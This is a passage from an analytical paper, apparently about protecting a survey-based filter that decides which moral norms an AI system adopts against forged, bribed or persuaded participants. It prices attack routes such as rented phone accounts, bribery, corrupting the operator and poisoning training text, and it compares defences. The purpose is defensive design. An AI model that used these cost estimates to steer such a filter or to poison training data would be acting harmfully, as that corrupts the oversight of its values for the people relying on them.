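The $3 monthly upkeep is also uncertain. According to the University of Cambridge, one SIM card can serve hundreds of platforms, and vendors recover its cost from the popular ones before profiting from the rest. If a vendor spread the $3 over 100 customers, upkeep would fall to 3 cents a month, and the bill would drop from $15.1 million to about $172,000.

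### One change at a time

The next table shows the effect of changing one setting of the reference filter while keeping the rest fixed. Genuine support grows by 2 points a year, and the blocker faces 60% support in every group unless the table gives another figure.

| Change | Forging bill without upkeep | Forging bill at $3 a month | Added delay to genuine change | Effect on blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
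| None | $21,000 | $15.1 million | None | Takes 80,000 accounts |
| W from 24 to 48 months | $21,000 | $30.3 million | 24 months | Same accounts, twice as long to break the run |
| k from 7 to 9 | $27,000 | $19.5 million | The wait for the ninth group | Takes 40,000 accounts |
| θ from 50% to 60% | $43,750 | $31.5 million | 5 years | At 70% support, takes 66,700 accounts instead of 160,000 |
| Twice as many genuine participants | $42,000 | $30.3 million | None | Takes 160,000 accounts |
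| Unannounced re-verification of the original number | Up to $15.1 million | Already included | None | One month's accounts cost $248,000 instead of $8,000 |
| Two years' registration before answers count | $21,000 | $30.3 million | None directly | At $3 a month, accounts cost $6 million |
| Auditors discover the campaign in 5% of months | $72,000 | $30.6 million | None, if they remove only false accounts | Little, since a one-month attack is soon over |
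| Auditors discover it in 10% of months | $263,000 | $72.9 million | As above | As above |

Raising k is the worst way to add robustness. Requiring nine groups instead of seven raises the forger's cost by 29% but halves the blocker's cost. Raising θ doubles the forger's cost but delays genuine change by five years.

Whether a longer window W or a higher threshold θ adds more to the attacker's cost per month of delay depends on account upkeep. At $3 per account per month, each extra month of window adds $630,000, while a higher threshold adds about $273,000 per month of delay. Without upkeep, a longer window adds nothing to the cost of accounts. For the reference filter, the two are equally effective when monthly upkeep b is about 3% of the account price a. If each account requires a $200 identity document, upkeep must therefore exceed about $6.40 a month for a longer window to be more effective.

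Maleki and colleagues derive a more general version of this point, the Resource Substitution Theorem. No rule can make an attacker's cost grow in proportion to both participants and time while the theorem's conditions on reusable resources hold. Lengthening W changes none of those conditions, but unannounced re-verification removes one, the attacker's ability to reuse what it bought, because a phone number rented for a few minutes can't receive next month's code. Re-verification can therefore raise the attacker's cost up to 700-fold without delaying anything, although shared SIM cards would shrink the increase to about eightfold.

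Some of these settings can replace one another. A 12-month window with twice as many participants costs the forger $15.2 million at $3 a month, about the same as the reference filter, and lets genuine change through a year sooner. This trade is less favourable when auditors are effective. If they discover the forgery in 5% of months, the reference filter costs $30.6 million to forge and the shorter one $21.5 million. Doubling the reference filter's window instead would raise the cost to $135 million, so a long window is worth most when detection is already good.

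### What the other safeguards cost

The most efficient options in the table seem to be those that don't change the timing: more participants, re-verification and better detection. They also burden honest people.

Increasing the number of participants requires more people who will answer when asked, and registering more names doesn't help if those people never reply. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, put Prolific's active American membership at around 110,000, and the reference filter already needs nine times as many people.

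Identity checks drive people away. In the Pew survey described earlier, only 49% of respondents agreed to give their name and address. If the same share of genuine participants accepted a document check, the forger would need about half as many false supporters, and the cost, at $200 each, would fall from $42 million to $20.6 million. That is still hundreds of times the cost of passing a phone check, so the loss of genuine participants isn't enough reason on its own to reject the document check.

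The more serious problem arises when the people who leave differ in their views from those who stay. Suppose a safeguard removes 10% of the genuine supporters of a new view and none of its opponents. True support of 52% is then measured as 49.4%. The safeguard was not supposed to affect timing, but a group now needs true support of 52.6% to pass instead of 50%. At 2 points a year, that takes another 16 months.

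Detection is especially prone to mistaking a real moral shift for a coordinated campaign, because the two look similar. In a real shift, many people change their answer to the same question within a few months, often after hearing the same arguments. Software that flags sudden agreement will therefore flag people who sincerely changed their minds, but not those who never did.

Even unbiased errors add up when people are tested repeatedly. The best tests in the study by Zhang and colleagues wrongly failed 2.4% of people. If errors were independent, a filter that tested everyone monthly and removed anyone who failed once would lose 44% of its genuine participants in two years. Under the same assumption, requiring two failures in a row would cut the loss to about 1%. In practice the same people would probably keep failing, perhaps because they type unusually or use a screen reader, so removing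 people after one failure would lose fewer than 44%, but the losses would be concentrated in particular groups.

The harm to privacy is harder to express in money. Re-verification requires the operator to keep a record that links each person to a phone or document, and auditing requires a history of that person's moral opinions. In some countries, people could go to prison because of what these records show. An attacker who stole the records would also have a list of people to persuade or bribe.

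Selvam and colleagues find similar trade-offs in Community Notes. Stricter account checks exclude legitimate contributors, and puzzles that stop automated rating slow down everyone else. A higher threshold holds back good notes. Making the data private would make attacks harder to plan, but it would also stop outsiders from checking the system. They prefer drawing raters at random, which excludes nobody, but the reference filter already draws them that way.

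Re-verification therefore still looks like the best value, provided the operator compares the past answers of people who drop out with those of people who stay. If the answers differ, the operator can correct the reading or loosen the re-verification requirement.

### The cheapest way in

A forger who finds the filter too expensive will look for another route. The effective cost of attack is

min(forging, persuading, bribing participants, corrupting the operator)

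and any strictness that raises the first figure above the lowest of the others is wasted. If the developer also trains the model on unfiltered text, poisoning that text belongs on the list too.

#### Persuasion

Persuading people costs P(θ − p) × c × n in each group, where P is the group's population, c the price of changing one mind, and n the number of times the attacker must repeat the work as people drift back. Forging and persuading both grow in proportion to the gap θ − p, so the gap cancels when one divides one by the other. Persuasion becomes the cheaper route once a false supporter costs more than

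(P/N) × (1 − θ) × c × n

This ceiling is also newly derived. With five million people per group, a pool of 100,000, a price of $48 and the earlier estimate of n at about 15, it comes to roughly $18,000 per false supporter. Even the strictest design in the first table costs a forger only $350, well below the point where the forger would switch to persuasion.

Chen and colleagues based the $48 figure on assumptions that favour chatbots over advertising. In their first experiment, a chatbot and a three-minute video each raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 percentage points immediately, and support was still 5 points higher about a month later. They then asked 12 experts how much of the video's effect would survive if it ran as an advertisement outside the laboratory. The median answer was 14%, but they used the lowest, 1%, while assuming that the chatbot would keep its full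 effect. At $50 per thousand viewings, the 1% assumption puts advertising at $100 per persuaded voter.

With the median answer, advertising would cost about $7 per voter, and the ceiling would fall from $18,000 to about $2,600, which is still higher than the cost of any identity check considered here. The attacker also needs 5.25 million persuaded voters. Chen and colleagues estimate that their paid Facebook and Instagram advertisement would produce 57,000 if it reached half of all American adults, and that talking to every active American on Prolific would produce 5,500.

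Chen and colleagues found that models from 2024 and early 2025 were no more persuasive than campaign advertisements, but chatbots may have improved since. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports on 18,978 conversations in which AI systems were reliably more persuasive than canvassers and championship debaters. The AI's advantage came from supplying more information faster, and coached experts could match it when the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length. In the last experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for a children's charity.

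Raising donations isn't the same as changing a moral view, and people still have to agree to the conversation. But if conversations became three times as effective at the same recruitment cost, $48 would fall to $16, and the ceiling in the reference case would be about $5,900. If everyone in the population were also registered (P = N), which could happen quickly with a filter for a small community, the ceiling would be only about $120, less than the price of a false document.

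#### Bribery

At a 50% threshold, bribing one opponent has the same effect as adding two false supporters. Raising the cost of a false supporter above half the cost of a bribe therefore adds no robustness, because the attacker can bribe opponents instead. If members would sell their answer for $5 a month, a bribe for the whole 24-month window would cost $120, so raising the cost of a false supporter would stop helping at $60. Keeping a phone number active already costs the forger more than that, at $72.

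Identity checks can't prevent bribery, because the bribed members are real. It helps if members can't prove how they answered, as with a secret ballot, because a briber then can't tell who kept the bargain. Keeping each month's sample secret also helps, since the briber must then pay 105,000 people rather than the roughly 1,050 whose answers would decide the reading.

#### Corrupting the operator

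Someone chooses the sample, removes suspicious accounts and publishes the result. An attacker who controls that person can skip the rest, including the wait if it is possible to rewrite past readings. The price is unknown, but the formula shows how it would limit the useful window. If corruption costs I, lengthening the window stops raising the cheapest price of an attack once W reaches

(I/(kM) − a)/b

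Suppose an attacker needed three employees to cooperate and each wanted $1 million. With upkeep at $3 a month, extending the window beyond about five months would not raise the attacker's minimum cost. If the employees wanted $10 million in total, that limit would be about 16 months. In either case, the rest of the reference filter's 24 months would delay genuine change without making an attack more expensive, though it might still catch something else, such as a temporary surge of sincere opinion.

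A designer in that position should focus on making the operator harder to corrupt instead. Splitting the work between organisations means an attacker has to corrupt several of them, which adds a breadth requirement without delaying genuine change. Letting outsiders recompute each result from anonymised answers would also help, though publishing too much could reveal who the participants are.

### Paying every month to deter a single attack

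An attacker can choose when to strike, so a filter has to be ready every month. Eric Budish's *Trust at Scale* (2024) shows how expensive this constant readiness can be for blockchains such as Bitcoin. Bitcoin pays computer owners, called miners, to add new blocks of transactions. Anyone who controls most of the network's computing power can rewrite recent transactions and spend the same money twice.

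His argument takes three steps. Miners keep joining until their combined costs equal the reward, so N* × c = p, where N* is the amount of computing power, c its cost per unit for each block and p the reward per block. An attacker who brings A times that power for t blocks pays A × N* × c × t, and this must exceed the value of the attack, V. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

p > V/(A × t)

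For each block, the Bitcoin network must pay miners an amount that is large compared with what a thief could gain from a single attack. If that potential gain grows a thousandfold, the payment must too. In recent years Bitcoin has paid miners about $250,000 per block, or $36 million a day.

The same reasoning works for a filter that relies on the effort of taking part. Suppose each of the GN genuine participants bears a cost c every month, and each false supporter costs the attacker the same. The participants together bear D = GNc a month, and the forger pays kMcW in all. To deter a forger with a prize of V,

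D > V × GN/(kMW)

In the reference filter, D must be about a fifth of V, so deterring a forger who stands to gain $100 million would cost honest participants $19.8 million a month, or $2.4 billion over ten years. Doubling the persistence window, W, halves the monthly cost because the forger has to pay for twice as long. A persistence window thus eases Budish's problem in a way that isn't possible with a quick attack on a blockchain, but it makes people whose views have really changed wait longer.

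Compensating participants for their costs weakens the filter. Budish proves that under ideal conditions for the attacker, the net cost of attacking a blockchain is zero, because the attacker collects the same rewards as an honest miner. Likewise, if the filter's operator gave everyone $3 a month to keep a phone number active, it would also refund the forger's upkeep, and the forger's bill would fall from $15.1 million back to $21,000. A cost deters forgers only if honest people bear it without compensation or if it falls more heavily on false accounts.

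#### Making attackers lose what they own

Budish compares Bitcoin to a bank that relies only on the number of guards at the door. An ordinary bank can also call the police, who protect many other buildings, and the threat of prison deters some robbers from trying. He estimates that an attack on a blockchain would cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much if the attacker also lost its equipment or capital.

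A filter could deter forgers at a lower cost to honest participants by requiring a refundable deposit instead of monthly effort. Suppose each participant deposits $50 and loses it if auditors prove the account false. A forger with 210,000 accounts risks $10.5 million. If auditors have a 5% chance of discovering the forgery each month, they have a 71% chance of catching it within 24 months, so a forger who plans to try once expects to lose about $7.4 million. At 5% interest, a million honest participants would give up $2.5 million a year in interest on their deposits. Requiring enough monthly effort to impose the same expected loss on the forger would cost honest participants $17.7 million a year.

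The deposit would exclude some poor people and punish anyone the auditors wrongly removed. A lifetime ban on the person behind a false or rented identity would be less harsh, and it would not affect honest participants unless they were banned by mistake.

Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2024), in *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus*, ask when a network can punish attackers without also hurting honest members. Their results depend on the attacker's share of the resources and on the reliability of the network:

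- If honest members may go offline, no design can guarantee such punishment against an attacker with half the resources or more.
- If honest members stay online but messages may be delayed without limit, the attacker needs only a third to escape.
- If honest members stay online and delays have a known limit, a suitable design can punish any attacker with less than two thirds.

An example with two equal groups, one honest and one lying, explains the first result. Their records conflict, and each group claims never to have heard from the other. A newcomer who sees only the records can't tell which group is lying, so any rule that punishes the liars would punish the honest group if the roles were reversed.

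These theorems concern networks with nobody in charge, so they don't apply to a filter whose operator can check documents or go to court. But auditors who had only the survey answers would face a similar difficulty. In each attacked group, 30,000 of the 65,000 apparent supporters (46%) are false, and auditors couldn't tell which ones from any single answer.

Budish and colleagues also say that targeted punishment requires proof of who broke the rules. The proof must reach honest members before the attacker can withdraw its money, and the members must then agree on a corrected record. Their work supports long waiting periods for withdrawals. A filter could hold deposits for a year after an update, which would raise the chance of catching the forger in time from 71% to 84% without delaying the update. Cancelling every registration after an attack would be a poor design, because it would punish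 a million honest people along with the forger.

### When a longer window enlarges the prize

The prize has been fixed so far, but it can grow with the window under hysteresis, where the filter also requires W months of contrary readings before it drops a norm. When a forger withdraws its accounts, the false norm stays in force for another W months. If each month is worth v to the forger, the prize is at least vW.

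One more month of window then adds v to the prize and kMb to the cost. A longer window therefore discourages the attack only if

kMb > v

In the reference filter with $3 upkeep, the left side is $630,000 a month. A company that would gain more than that from a favourable norm profits more from the attack as the window gets longer. If accounts need no upkeep, any gain is enough.

Discovery changes the condition, because extra months cost more when the forger has to restart. With a monthly hazard h and the loss of all accounts at each discovery, it becomes

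kM × (b + ah) × (1 − h)^(−(W + 1)) > v

At 5% a month, the left side is about $2.3 million for a 24-month window and $14.4 million for a 60-month one. Without upkeep, it is $3,800 at 24 months. Good detection can make a long window worthwhile again, but cheap accounts undo most of the benefit. Both conditions are new, and neither accounts for the possibility that the forger cares less about gains that arrive years later.

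#### Keeping a forged norm alive

A forger may gain much more than vW. Suppose the filter adopts a norm at 50% support and drops it only after 24 consecutive months in which fewer than seven groups reach 40%. To keep the norm, a forger needs to get seven groups to 40% only once every 24 months. If true support is 35%, that takes 8,333 false supporters in each of the seven groups for one month. At $3.10 each, they cost $181,000, or about $7,500 for each month the norm survives.

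Forging the adoption of a view with 45% true support takes 70,000 false supporters and a one-time payment of about $5 million. After the forger leaves, support returns to 45%, which is above the 40% limit for dropping a norm, so the filter never drops it. Hysteresis was supposed to protect genuine majorities from noise, but here it protects a norm that only a large minority supports.

Shortening the period or raising the limit to 50% would make reversal easier, but either change would also help an attacker remove a genuine norm. The last column below shows the cost of adding enough false opponents to remove a norm that 60% of every group supports, at $0.10 plus $3 a month each.

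| The filter drops a norm when too few groups reach | True support 35%: forged norm survives | True support 45%: forged norm survives | Bill for removing a genuine norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% for 24 months | 24 months | Indefinitely | $14.4 million |
| 40% for 6 months | 6 months | Indefinitely | $3.6 million |
| 50% for 24 months | 24 months | 24 months | $5.8 million |
| 50% for 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | $1.4 million |

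None of these rules does both tasks well. The fastest rule cuts a forger's gain by three quarters, but it lets an attacker with a modest budget remove a norm that most people hold.

A recount avoids much of this conflict. If auditors prove that some accounts were fake, the operator recalculates the original 24 months without them and restores the old norm at once if the shift no longer passes. Ordinary changes of opinion would still have to meet the slower test. Opponents of a genuine norm can't trigger a quick reversal just by adding accounts, because it requires evidence of forgery.

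An opponent might instead plant false supporters and arrange for auditors to find them, hoping to discredit the change. This would work if the rule cancelled every norm that involved fraud, but under a recount, a genuine majority remains after the planted accounts are removed. Careless auditors could still remove honest supporters along with the false ones. The recount also requires the operator to keep old answers in a form it can link to accounts, which further reduces privacy.

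### Which attackers each design stops

The next table compares the cost of attacking several designs with what four known attackers spent: Steve Kramer ($500), Archimedes Group ($812,000), Stoic ($2 million) and Project Lakhta ($35 million). The attack costs exclude wages and discovery. The blocker acts for one month against 60% support.

| Design, with a 24-month window | Forging bill | Known budgets that would cover forging | Blocking bill | Known budgets that would cover blocking |
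|---|---|---|---|---|
| American number once, easy surveys | $56,500 | Archimedes, Stoic, Lakhta | $21,000 | Archimedes, Stoic, Lakhta |
| American number once, harder surveys | $296,000 | Archimedes, Stoic, Lakhta | $25,000 | Archimedes, Stoic, Lakhta |
| British number that stays active | $15.1 million | Lakhta | $248,000 | Archimedes, Stoic, Lakhta |
| The same, with two years' registration first | $30.3 million | Lakhta, with little left over | $6 million | Lakhta |
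| Identity document, harder survey for everyone monthly | $73.4 million | None | $16.5 million | Lakhta |

A phone check stops a lone prankster and hardly anyone else. Requiring the number to stay active makes faking a change too expensive for the two commercial firms, but either could still block a genuine change for less than a third of the smaller firm's budget. Requiring two years' registration prevents this, since a blocker can no longer buy accounts a month before using them. However, it also delays the influence of young adults and recent immigrants, and if they favour the new view more than others do, it will delay the change too.

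The table probably understates the risk from patient attackers. Each account can answer many moral questions, so a government that maintained 210,000 of them could spread the cost over every norm it wanted to change. At ten norms, the $15.1 million bill falls to $1.5 million each. Budish makes a related complaint that Bitcoin guards small payments as heavily as large ones. A filter with looser requirements on minor questions could save honest people some trouble, but forgers could then use those questions to build up convincing histories at low cost.

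A government with $100 million and several years to spend could afford to defeat even the strictest design in the table. Also raising θ to 60% would increase the cost of forging a shift to about $153 million, but it would delay genuine change by another five years, and the government could still try to corrupt the operator. Independent operators, a secret sample and a quick recount are more useful at that level because they still help when an attacker can afford every false supporter it needs.
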